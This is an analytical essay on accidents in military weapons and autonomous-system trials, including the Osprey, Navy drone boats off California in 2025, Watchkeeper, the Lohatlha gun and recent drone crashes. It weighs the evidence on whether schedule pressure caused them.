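In the 2014 study, 16 of the 43 Navy programmes had trouble conducting tests, often because ships or targets were unavailable, but each of the 16 also had some other cause of delay. Operational tests also added little to the cost of acquisition, an average of 0.65% across 78 programmes.

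These studies are good evidence that testers are not usually to blame for delays. They are much weaker evidence about what makes programmes late, because they include almost no programmes that finished on time. Testers found problems in 76% of the late programmes in 2014, but that figure would not explain why some programmes were late if testers found problems just as often in those that finished on time.

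The studies also cannot measure the harm from rushing, because they count faults that tests found. A programme that skipped its hardest test and delivered a faulty weapon on time would not appear in them. If officials set a standard that users don't need, the studies still classify the months that engineers spend meeting it as a problem with the weapon. Carter's team did conclude that the Pentagon's process for setting requirements was "broken".

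DOT&E had a stake in the 2014 study's findings. Inside Defense's *Key Issues USAF depot plan LSM design FLRAA program schedule* noted that the study could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. The counts may still be right, and critics could check them because DOT&E published a case study for each programme.

DOT&E (2011) cited a GAO finding that schedules grew by 40% in programmes that reduced, deferred or dropped requirements, compared with 8% in programmes whose requirements did not change. Cutting requirements could have caused delays by disrupting the work, but it is more likely that programmes that were already late cut requirements to catch up.

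The V-22 panel compared the Osprey's accident rate with those of three fighters at the same stage of testing. The Osprey had three major accidents in 3,883 flight hours, or 77 per 100,000 hours, compared with 79 for the F-14A, 61 for the F/A-18 and 50 for the F-16A. By this measure the Osprey was not unusual, although more people had died in it than in the other three aircraft combined. But three accidents are too few for a firm comparison, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 226 per 100,000 hours.

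GAO examined the reported causes of serious Osprey accidents in service. Of the 242 causes, 138 were human error during operations and 73 were failures of parts or systems. The human errors included poor risk management, supervision and training. An accident that happened because a commander rushed a crew's training to meet a date would probably be recorded under one of those headings, so a count like this can't show how often haste was involved.

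### A test for blaming haste

Nearly every programme has deadlines, and nearly every programme leaves something untested. An accident in a late programme is therefore weak evidence that the deadline caused it. To blame haste, an investigator should be able to show three things:

1. There was a fixed date.
2. The team skipped or shortened a step because of that date.
3. The step would probably have caught the fault.

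The Osprey trials at Marana were under schedule pressure. The Navy was due to decide on full-rate production in December 2000, and the Marine Corps planned to have the aircraft in service by mid-2001. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Schafer, who was flying in another Osprey on the night of the crash, told Marine Corps Times in *The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers* (2016) that the test team faced unrealistic deadlines and felt obliged to report favourably. "Our enemy was the pressure from the timeline," he said. Schafer is not a neutral witness, because he was a friend of the dead pilots and felt guilty that he had not told them to break off. The dates were also not completely fixed, since the first plan had been for the Osprey to enter service in 1992.

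GAO's documents are better evidence that the schedule led managers to shorten the tests, though they also give cost as a reason. According to the panel, test pilots had flown ten test points below 40 knots before the crash, and in seven of them they descended faster than the limit of 800 feet per minute. The Navy then stopped testing faster descents because the operational test team said it could work within the limit. DOT&E noted that other military helicopter programmes had also left such descents untested and relied on general restrictions. The Osprey programme might therefore have stopped at the same point even with plenty of time. Managers probably wanted to cut the tests because of the schedule and thought the limit made it safe to do so.

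It is harder to say whether the missing tests would have prevented the crash. The fastest descent before the accident was 1,700 feet a minute, and pilots later entered full vortex ring state only at 2,600 or more. GAO gives the speeds and weights of the 16 unflown conditions but not their descent rates, so those tests might not have involved descents fast enough to cause it. The crew had also broken an existing limit.

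But the manual's warning about that limit was unclear and appeared in a section about a different problem with a confusingly similar name. The Navy's operational testers blamed incomplete testing for the lack of a clear explanation. A 1995 safety record included the loss of lift but not the violent roll, and listed training as the only control. Further tests at a safe height could have revealed the roll. Pilots who knew that the aircraft might turn over with almost no warning would have had a much stronger reason to abandon the approach.

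Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, reviewed the Marana crash and in 2016 cleared the pilots of sole blame. He wrote that it was "impossible to point to a single 'fatal factor'". In a letter quoted in the watchdog group POGO's *Pilots Officially Cleared of Responsibility in V-22 Crash*, he also wrote that deficiencies in the development, engineering and safety programmes had "likely contributed". An unnamed insider, in The Cipher Brief's *Reports reveal unaddressed Osprey risks*, attributed the problems with the test plan to pressure to speed up a late programme. On this evidence, haste was probably one cause of the crash, along with the lead crew's mistakes, the tailwind and the poor manual.

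The missile defence failures meet all three conditions more easily. The president set the date, and the Pentagon installed interceptors before trying to launch the final version at a target. The faults appeared when it finally tried, but nobody was hurt because no enemy missile came.

The North Carolina crash does not meet these criteria. Testing the software with the damaged hydraulics and a pilot at the controls would very likely have exposed the fault. But Boeing had settled for analysis instead of such a test in 1996, before the flight tests fell behind, and its test equipment at the time had only a limited ability to include a pilot. The panel did not attribute the lack of this test to the schedule. Someone who knew only that the programme was late and had lost two aircraft in eight months would probably have blamed the deadline for both crashes.

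## The drone boat trials off California in 2025

Far less is public about the drone boats the U.S. Navy tested off California in 2025 than about the Osprey crashes, although the boats are much closer to the AI systems that armed forces are buying now. In May, more than a dozen boats stopped during an exercise and drifted. In June, one capsized the support boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. In July, one drone boat ran over another. The Navy doesn't seem to have released an investigation report on any of these events. Most of the detail comes from journalists, whose sources are largely anonymous, and from the companies involved.

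### The idle boats in May

The Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift near other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post critical of Anduril.

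The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the excerpted report, puts the number of boats that failed at over a dozen, and Anduril has mentioned only "several", though the excerpt could be read as meaning that all 30 failed.

A failure on this scale almost certainly came from a fault the boats shared or from the same bad input. If each of 30 boats independently had a 5% chance of idling, the chance of 13 or more idling on one outing would be less than one in a billion.

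A cautious designer would want a drone boat to stop when it can't use its instructions, since it might otherwise carry on with a mistaken plan. But someone then has to fetch it. Three support boats, each towing one drone boat at a time, would need five rounds to bring in 13.

The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors complained in a routine follow-up report of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

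Both judgements could be right, because the Navy was describing how the exercise had gone and the sailors were describing what could happen next time. The sailors' warning deserves weight because such reports rarely contain comments like these and the sailors had no contract to protect. But they may not have known the exact cause of the fault.

Anduril replied to this and other critical reports in November 2025. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's position that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for faults to appear. Anduril also said that engineers had fixed the boats' software fault before testing resumed.

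Anduril is right that trials should expose faults, but some faults can be found more safely at the quay. Loading the same inputs into all 30 boats there might have revealed a wrong setting, though it would have missed a problem that arose only when the boats exchanged data at sea. It is unclear from the public accounts which kind of fault occurred.

The company also said that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the reported failures are a small part of that work. These figures don't show how reliable Lattice was on boats, because the test total includes other products and Anduril gave no count of failures.

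### The capsizing on 23 June

The Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is a 16-foot uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. On the afternoon of 23 June, support boats were towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor, about a mile north of the naval base at Port Hueneme. They were heading for a test, part of Replicator, of two rival autonomy programs, one from Anduril and one from the defence contractor L3Harris.

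The fullest account is by Manson (2026), in *Project Maven*, in a passage reposted as Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). She describes this sequence:

1. The drone boats left under tow with their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. The plan was to switch it on only when they were far enough out to sea.
2. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message to a boat running L3Harris software. The message released the safety lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode.
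3. The autonomy came on. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so the boat sped away with the tow line still attached.
4. It repeatedly accelerated and slowed down, then swung across in front of the support boat from left to right.
5. The captain of the support boat had no way to take control of the drone boat. His own boat capsized and he fell into the water.
6. The drone boat, still attached, turned back and came towards the capsized boat at speed.
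7. The captain of another support boat put his vessel between the drone boat and the man in the water, and a third support boat picked him up. The whole episode had lasted three minutes.

The 80-metre rule may have made sense in open water, but a boat on a shorter tow line could not obey it because it could not get far enough from the support boat. Docks and moored boats were probably within 80 metres too, so there may have been nowhere in the harbour where the boat could comply. It was therefore essential to keep the autonomy off until the boats reached open water, but a single message from the dock was enough to turn it on.

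It is not clear why the autonomy mode started, and Manson writes only that it "had somehow turned on". Releasing a lock should only allow a boat to enter the mode, not make it do so. An earlier command to start may still have been waiting, or the operator's message may have both released the lock and started the mode. If an earlier command was waiting, the engineers needed to make the boat discard old commands as well as protect the lock.

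Manson also says that nobody has explained why the boat turned back. The distance rule should have sent it the other way. The tow line may be the reason. If it was tied to the drone boat's bow, it would have pulled the bow round when it went taut, and the engine would then have driven the boat towards the captain even if the software was steering away from him.

### Three accounts of the same accident

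On 1 July, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* gave the Navy's version, quoting a spokesperson for its Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR). A Reuters report by David Jeans on 20 August added an explanation from a person with direct knowledge of the matter. Manson's book followed in 2026.

| Question | NAVWAR | Reuters | Manson |
|---|---|---|---|
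| What started it? | An "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on | Software failures and human error | A message from the dock that released the safety lock |
| Was a person at fault? | No answer | Yes, in part | Yes |
| How did the support boat capsize? | The drone boat accelerated past it and capsized it | The drone boat suddenly accelerated | The drone boat moved erratically while still on the line |
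| Which drone boat was it? | No confirmation of the model | A BlackSea boat | A GARC running L3Harris software |
| Who rescued the captain? | Emergency responders | Not stated | The crew of another support boat |

The accounts of the rescue are compatible, since a support boat could have pulled the captain out before the emergency services arrived. He declined medical attention.

The difference over the cause matters more because each version calls for a different repair. If the command turned the engine on directly, as NAVWAR said, a lock on the autonomy mode might not have stopped it. If the command released the lock, as Manson says, the engine control may have worked as designed.

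Reuters' source said the causes included poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside companies' autonomy software. The source was describing the June and July accidents together, so this may apply more to one than the other. If the boat's own computer and the autonomy software had different information about whether the boat was allowed to move, that would help explain the June accident.

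Manson's version is probably the best guide to the June accident because it is the most specific and reports the diagnosis of a safety investigation, whereas NAVWAR was relying on preliminary findings eight days after the event. Even so, calling the cause a "fat-finger mistake" puts too much weight on the operator, since operators will sometimes press the wrong thing. If one command in 1,000 is a mistake and a team sends 50 a day, it should expect a mistake about every 20 days. The design has to make those mistakes harmless, especially when a tow line connects the drone boat to another crew.

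Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) quoted NAVWAR's phrase about an inadvertent command but attributed the command to "a human participant". NAVWAR had declined to say whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. The article also said the drone boat hit the support boat. Neither NAVWAR nor Manson mentions an impact, and a sideways pull on the tow line could have capsized the support boat without one.

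### What changed after June

NAVWAR said that everyone involved immediately held a safety stand-down, a pause in work to deal with safety problems, and that the organisers were adding safety procedures. According to Manson, the drone boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

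The button is the most valuable of these changes if it disconnects the engine's drive, rather than just stopping the boat from accepting autonomy commands.

A clear mode display helps the crew notice a problem before they leave the dock. It would have helped much less once the boat had lurched forward, because the captain still could not have stopped it. He needed a stop control of his own or a quick way to release the tow line under load. The public accounts of the repairs mention neither.

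Sharing lessons should help because the same model of boat can run either company's software. If a GARC handles an old command badly, both Anduril and L3Harris need to know. But the companies were competing for the same work, and a company that reports its own near miss gives its rival an advantage. A programme office can solve this by making such reports a condition of taking part for every company.

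The Navy was also buying GARCs in quantity while the trials were still exposing basic faults. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens a month, and The Maritime Executive reported in August that the company had delivered more than 100. Buying boats during testing is a form of concurrency, and it means someone has to fit the button by hand to each finished boat. Public accounts do not give the number of boats that received one.

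### The collision in July

The July accident happened at a naval test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous drone boats. A boat made by Saronic, a competitor of BlackSea, stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat struck the stalled boat's right side, shot over its deck and landed in the water.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision. According to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, two sources confirmed that the videos were genuine, and Reuters matched the landscape to terrain images and read the name GARC-096 on the moving boat. The Maritime Executive identified the drifting boat by sight as a Saronic Corsair and described the GARC approaching fast, hitting a wave and rising out of the water just before the impact.

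The wave helps to explain why the GARC went over the other boat instead of stopping against its side, but not why the GARC was heading at high speed for a stationary boat. The international collision regulations require a moving motor vessel to keep clear of one that can't manoeuvre.

A GARC can steer itself or obey a remote operator, and the reports do not make clear which this one was doing. If it was steering itself, its sensors may have missed the Corsair, or its software may have detected the Corsair but planned badly. If an operator was steering, they may not have known that the Corsair had stopped. The only published explanation comes from Reuters' source, who attributed the accident to a mixture of software failures and human error. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

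The Corsair's stall was dangerous mainly because at least one other boat was left running fast nearby while people worked on the fault. A simple rule would be to stop every boat when any boat stops without explanation. That rule is unpopular at a showcase because one fault halts the whole display, but there is no public evidence that the organisers considered stopping and decided against it.

In April, the Navy office that bought the boats had praised a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward", but the demonstration had given little warning of these problems. Even if it went exactly as planned, it could show how the software would behave after a mistaken message during a tow, or when another company's boat stopped in its path, only if the organisers had included those situations.

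### The paused contract and later events

Jeans reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million after the July accident. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomy software, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. A spokesperson later told Manson that the operator who caused the June accident did not work for L3Harris, and that the software had shown it could control platforms from different manufacturers.

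Who employed the operator affects legal responsibility, but not whether a boat under tow should have accepted the message. L3Harris supplied software for some of the boats in the tests, but Reuters did not report which program was running on either of the two that collided in July, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris software caused the collision.

By August 2025 the Navy was also reviewing the office that bought its drone boats, and people familiar with the review said the Navy might restructure or close the office. Its head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, had lost his post in May after the Naval Inspector General substantiated a complaint against him. The June or July accident could not have been the reason, because it happened later.

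GAO has since examined the Navy's work on robotic and autonomous systems more broadly. In June 2026, it released an unclassified version of a classified 2025 report (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

Awesome Capital's *US Deploys Ukrainian-Style Drone Boat In Iran War* (2026), a blog post relaying Reuters, said in March 2026 that American forces had deployed GARC drone boats in the Middle East for their operation against Iran. Commanders evidently thought the boats were useful enough to send. Because a GARC can also work by remote control, the deployment is only weak evidence that its autonomy had improved.

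Anduril's Lattice has also been used at sea again. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* described a demonstration of about three and a half hours near Long Beach, California, on a 368-ton former Navy support ship. According to the companies, it included coordinated operations with several vessels and responses to system failures, while control stations ashore monitored the ship. Practising failures is better than showing only what works, but a few hours on one large ship are little evidence of how well a launch of 30 small boats at once would go.

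### Was the August deadline to blame?

To blame haste for an accident, an investigator needs a deadline, a step that the team skipped to meet it, and good reason to think that the step would have caught the fault. The June accident meets the first condition, since Replicator was due to deliver its drones by the end of August 2025, about ten weeks later. Manson puts the gap at less than two months and writes that "the pressure was building". But the deadline was for deliveries, and she does not identify anyone who insisted that the boats sail that afternoon.

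The timing of the accidents is weaker evidence of schedule pressure than it looks. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy had planned to expand its trials of small drone boats in the area between April and August. Any accident in that period would have happened within about five months of the deadline, whatever its cause. More outings also lead to more accidents, even if each outing is as safe as before. If one in 100 outings goes wrong, a programme that makes 100 a month will average three incidents every three months.

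No public evidence shows that the team skipped a step in June because of the deadline. The engines were in neutral, the autonomy was off and a software lock was in place. The boat had no physical lock, which would probably have prevented the accident if the crew had set it. A button is quick and cheap to add compared with most changes to a boat, so it seems more likely that nobody had seen the need for one than that the engineers left it out to save time. A hurried hazard analysis could explain that oversight, but engineers can also miss a hazard when they have enough time.

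Despite the deadline, Replicator's officials were, by Manson's account, still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, or sending one on a mission that required it to coordinate with other vehicles or follow a specific attack plan. The initiative also fell well short of its delivery target. Officials under pressure can be very careful about weapons and still rush routine parts of a trial, such as towing.

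The May incident comes closer to meeting the second condition, because the sailors wanted someone to vet the software configuration, which suggests that nobody had vetted it properly before. But they did not mention a deadline in their published comments. Their warning should not be treated as a prediction of the June accident, because it concerned Anduril's software and the drone boat that capsized the support boat was running L3Harris's.

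The July event was a showcase, which puts pressure on organisers to keep the boats moving. Nobody has publicly identified a test that they skipped, and the reports do not contain enough detail about why the GARC took the course it did to tell which test would have helped.

The difficulty of the task, rather than schedule pressure, could plausibly explain all three events. Jeans notes that Ukraine's successful drone boats are mostly remote-controlled, whereas the United States wants boats that can operate in swarms without human command. In California, companies were also combining one firm's boats with another's software, and faults where the two connect are likely even on a generous schedule. T.X. Hammes, an autonomous weapons expert at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that a system used to taking years over a decision was now being asked to "move fast". He described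 the pressure on the Navy fairly, but he did not attribute any particular accident to it.

The programme's own papers could largely settle whether haste or poor analysis was to blame. The case for haste would be strong if an early test plan included a towing rehearsal and a later one dropped it to save a week, or if records showed a manager refusing an engineer's request for more time because of the August date. Poor analysis would be the better explanation if the hazard record never listed accidental engagement under tow, even in drafts written long before the deadline.

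## Other accidents and what their causes show

Britain's official inquiries into the crashes of its Watchkeeper drone explain far more than anything published about the boat accidents off California. Few other accidents are as well documented. Most public information about the failures of Anduril's aircraft comes from journalists and the company itself. The armed forces withheld the full report on the anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, so the public has little more than ministers' statements.

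### Anvil, Altius and Fury

Anduril's Anvil is a drone that knocks other drones out of the air. The company says it navigates to its target autonomously after a cue from the company's Lattice software, according to Polygon Journal's *U.S. Steps Closer to Fielding Autonomous Drone Interceptor*. In August 2025, an Anvil crashed during testing in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres, The Daily Upside reported. Neither Anduril nor the government seems to have published a cause.

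Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, replied that the fire had covered 0.0002% of the test site. He added that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, has more than 200 range fires a year with fully mature weapons (TBPN Digest, *Anduril pushes back on WSJ "We fail a lot" hit piece*, 2025). If 22 acres were 0.0002% of the site, the site would cover about 11 million acres, more than a sixth of Oregon, so the percentage is either a mistake or refers to something other than land, such as airspace. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is fairer, but it requires the number of flights and shots at each site. Because range fires are foreseeable, it would also help to know whether the team had a fire crew standing by and a rule against flying in dry, windy weather.

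The fire did not delay Anvil for long. On 17 September, it intercepted drones in several demonstrations at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Falcon Peak*.

Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed at Eglin that November. Altius can scout or carry explosives, and soldiers normally use it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A military plane released the first drone to test its flight and surveillance abilities, but the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. The second spiralled to earth in a separate test. These details come from an Air Force test summary cited in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but would not comment further, and no official cause is public.

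An Anduril spokesperson called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. If the two crashes were the only failures in 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2%. But Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed, so there may have been more than two.

Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet fighter, was damaged on the ground in August 2025 when its engine sucked in a nail during a test. Anduril said the nail came from a temporary test instrument and had nothing to do with the aircraft's design. The jet first flew on 31 October, two months after its main competitor. A company spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes that an operator launches the semi-autonomous jet with a button and supervises while it follows its flight path and lands by itself.

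### Watchkeeper's landing logic

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, built under a contract with Thales. A crew in a ground station sends it commands, but the onboard computer has full control of the flying surfaces and lands the aircraft automatically. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes how the software detects a touchdown:

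1. When the laser altimeters measure a height of less than one metre, the software starts looking for a touchdown.
2. It looks for the movement that a landing usually causes, a jolt upwards as the main wheels hit the runway while the nose drops.
3. If it detects that movement and the aircraft isn't bouncing, it registers a landing and pushes the nose down, so that the front wheel grips the runway and can steer.

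On 16 October 2014, a Watchkeeper drone on a training flight was approaching West Wales Airport when its software registered that it had landed while it was still 10 to 15 feet above the ground (FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*). The nose dropped, and the crash wrecked the aircraft. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* adds that the crew were civilians working for a contractor. The inquiry found that the software had functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, called its logic "not fit for purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

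A second aircraft crashed in a similar way at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015, during a training flight for two newly qualified operators. Visibility was 200 metres, the ground radar that normally guides the landing had failed, and the aircraft had already abandoned two approaches. The crew then selected Master Override, which prevents the aircraft from abandoning a landing automatically. Less obviously, it also makes the software ignore both laser altimeters if they fail or disagree close to the runway, and start checking for touchdown at a height of 20 metres instead of 1 metre.

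At seven metres (23 feet), the Watchkeeper aircraft pitched 35 degrees nose down and hit the runway. Nobody was hurt. Watchkeeper normally begins to flatten its descent at that height, so the manoeuvre may have caused the movement that the software mistook for a landing.

Thales had fitted a physical switch to the main wheels of a prototype, but dropped it because the same type had sometimes failed on an earlier drone and rough landing strips made damage more likely. The production aircraft has a switch on the front wheel, but it only stops the laser and radar from operating on the ground. Thales had a sensible reason for avoiding a fragile part. However, if the software misses a real touchdown, the aircraft may abandon the landing and have to try again, whereas if it registers a false one, the aircraft dives into the runway. A designer should accept quite a few missed touchdowns to avoid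 one false one.

The military aviation regulator issued safety advice in February 2015 and the Army resumed flying in March, so the flawed logic was still in use when the second aircraft crashed. The inquiry panel later warned that flying with this logic carried "an undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would cause a false touchdown (The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016)).

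Two more Watchkeepers fell into the sea off Wales in 2017, for reasons unrelated to the landing logic. The first was on a trial of ice detection, and its crew flew it up to 8,800 feet to find icing conditions. Moisture built up in the probes that measure airspeed, the automatic controls responded to bad data, and the aircraft stalled. The inquiry concluded that the design of the air data system limited the aircraft's ability to fly safely in cloud and rain, according to UAS Vision's *2017 Watchkeeper Crash Report Published*.

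That crash happened on 3 February, and a panel began investigating on 15 February (Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019)). The authority's *Service Inquiry Investigation into Accident Involving a Watchkeeper at Cardigan Bay* (2019) records the loss of the second aircraft on 24 March, long before the first inquiry had finished. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who later led the authority, criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making too little use of simulation and data. Another Watchkeeper later hit a tree during a test at West Wales Airport, according to Forces News.

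### The gun at Lohatlha

The deadliest of these accidents happened in training rather than in a field trial, with a weapon that the South African army had used since 1991. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape, one of eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns swung left and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota said that the crews had set the guns to manual on the day of the accident, which people often cite as a case of a robot killing its operators. In manual mode the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place, while in electric mode a computer keeps the barrels within preset limits (Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). All eight guns faced the same way, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while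 the others continued. It swung round when its crew resumed firing.

Early accounts differ on how long the gun fired. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported that it fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that MPs were told the burst lasted an eighth of a second. If Lekota's count was right, that would mean at least 120 shots a second, which is far too fast for such a gun.

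In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, and inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also ruled out software and human negligence.

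Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, disagreed, saying the available information suggested that the crew had not fitted the end-stops, which keep the barrels within a safe arc and cut the power if they start to leave it (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*). The two explanations could both be true, since a broken pin could have made the gun swing and, without end-stops, nothing would have stopped it. A minister's reply quoted in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATHLA REPORT* suggests that the armed forces considered the finished report too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

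The board recommended a redesign and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again. A fixed mechanical stop would have protected the other crews whichever part failed, and would also have protected the visitors at the Sergeant York demonstration.

### A drone fighter crash in 2026

The best-documented trial accident of 2026 involved Fury's main competitor, General Atomics' YFQ-42A. On 6 April one of these uncrewed jets crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Citing a safety review, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. According to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), the company and the Air Force reviewed the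 accident jointly, and test flights resumed on 20 May with corrected software.

The autopilot handles the basics of flying. It is separate from the "AI pilot" that other companies are developing to choose manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The accident is therefore weak evidence about military AI in the narrow sense, although an AI pilot cannot fly well if it relies on an autopilot that has the aircraft's balance wrong. The company's president told Aviation Week that the faulty autopilot was a new high-performance design for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

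Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash supported the service's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" and so field the aircraft sooner. He described the programme as set up to learn even from "failing forward" (Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). Losing an uncrewed aircraft over a desert is much better than discovering the fault beside a crewed fighter. Helfrich also said the team had "pushed the envelope", but a miscalculated weight shortly after take-off does not sound like a fault at the limits of the aircraft's performance.

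Similar official findings from outside the United States are hard to find for 2026, and an earlier case from Iran shows how little information may become public. In September 2023 a military drone crashed there during a test flight and injured two people, according to the Associated Press's *Military drone crashes during test flight in Iran, injuring 2* (2023). Photographs of the wreckage on social media suggested that the drone was a type that carries bombs.

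### When a failure is worth having

Anduril's general defence is that engineers who never see a failure are not testing hard enough. *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, supports this with Cold War examples. The Thor missile exploded just above its launch pad in 1957, and its problems informed the successful Minuteman. The Corona spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned film.

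The article picked these examples from programmes that eventually succeeded, so they show that a good programme can fail often at first, but not that a programme that fails often is good. The Sergeant York also failed in tests, and it never became good enough to keep. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, the company's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the criticism came from established companies trying to undermine a rival. That may be why some stories reached reporters, but it doesn't explain the drone crashes.

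A failed trial is justified if the team could not have learned the same thing more safely and cheaply, if the failure could not hurt anyone, and if the team finds the cause before it takes the same risk again. Anduril's handling of another Altius fault seems to meet this standard. By the company's own account, routine checks at a separate site showed that a software problem made the launch tube recoil dangerously, so it paused a demonstration and fixed the problem, and the drone flew two days later (Chomsky). Two days leave little time for regression tests, but the team did prioritize fixing the fault over keeping the demonstration on schedule.

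Anduril's small Ghost helicopter is a more mixed case. The company sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, where Russian jamming defeated many of them, and it used what it learned to build the Ghost X. No test range could have fully reproduced that jamming. But a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Testers could have explored some of that at home. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The fault may have been ordinary, but soldiers should not have been that close to the aircraft.

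A trial has probably begun too early if a simple check on the ground would have found the fault. Engineers can weigh an aircraft, find its balance point and test the autopilot in a simulator with a range of weight and balance values. General Atomics has not published enough detail to tell whether such a test would have revealed the YFQ-42A's error before the crash. The error may have depended on something that happens only in flight, in which case a flight trial was needed to find it.

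The second Watchkeeper crash is the clearest failure to learn from an earlier accident. The first crash had already revealed that the software could register a landing in midair, and a year later a Watchkeeper was landing in fog with the same flaw. The 2017 icing trial was better justified, because testers were looking for a condition that is hard to simulate and were flying over the sea, away from people. Judging by Felton's criticism, they could still have learned more beforehand from simulation and existing data.

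Lessons also have to reach everyone who uses the machine. The maker of the guns at Lohatlha knew that a pin had broken abroad, but the South African army did not. The same concern applies to Altius, because by the time the two crashed at Eglin, Anduril had already sent hundreds to Ukraine and others to Taiwan. A fault in a product already in service may be present in every unit that soldiers hold, so it concerns more people than a fault in an early prototype would.

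In its reply to critics, Anduril cited the view that an "85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is a good argument about performance, since a drone that finds 85% of its targets may be very useful. It doesn't apply to safety controls such as the stop command, because a drone that fails to stop 15% of the time is too dangerous for people to stand near.

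### Applying the test for haste

None of the accidents in the table meets all three conditions for blaming haste.

| Accident | Fixed date | Step skipped to meet it | Would the step have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, 2025 | None known | None known | Cause not public |
| Altius, 2025 | Date of the Eglin demonstration | None known | Cause not public |
| Fury, 2025 | First flight due by the end of the year | None known | A check for loose parts might have |
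| Watchkeeper, 2014 and 2015 | In 2015, a training course due to start in January | None identified | Tests of the landing logic with bad height data might have |
| Watchkeeper, 2017 | None known | None identified | More simulation might have |
| Lohatlha, 2007 | None known | Only a suspicion about old upgrades | Not if a worn pin was the cause |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | Production choice due by 30 September | None identified | A simulator test might have |

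Fury comes closest to evidence that a developer was not rushing. Air Force leaders first expected it to fly before the end of the summer, and Anduril let that date pass. The formal deadline was the end of the year, so the company still had time.

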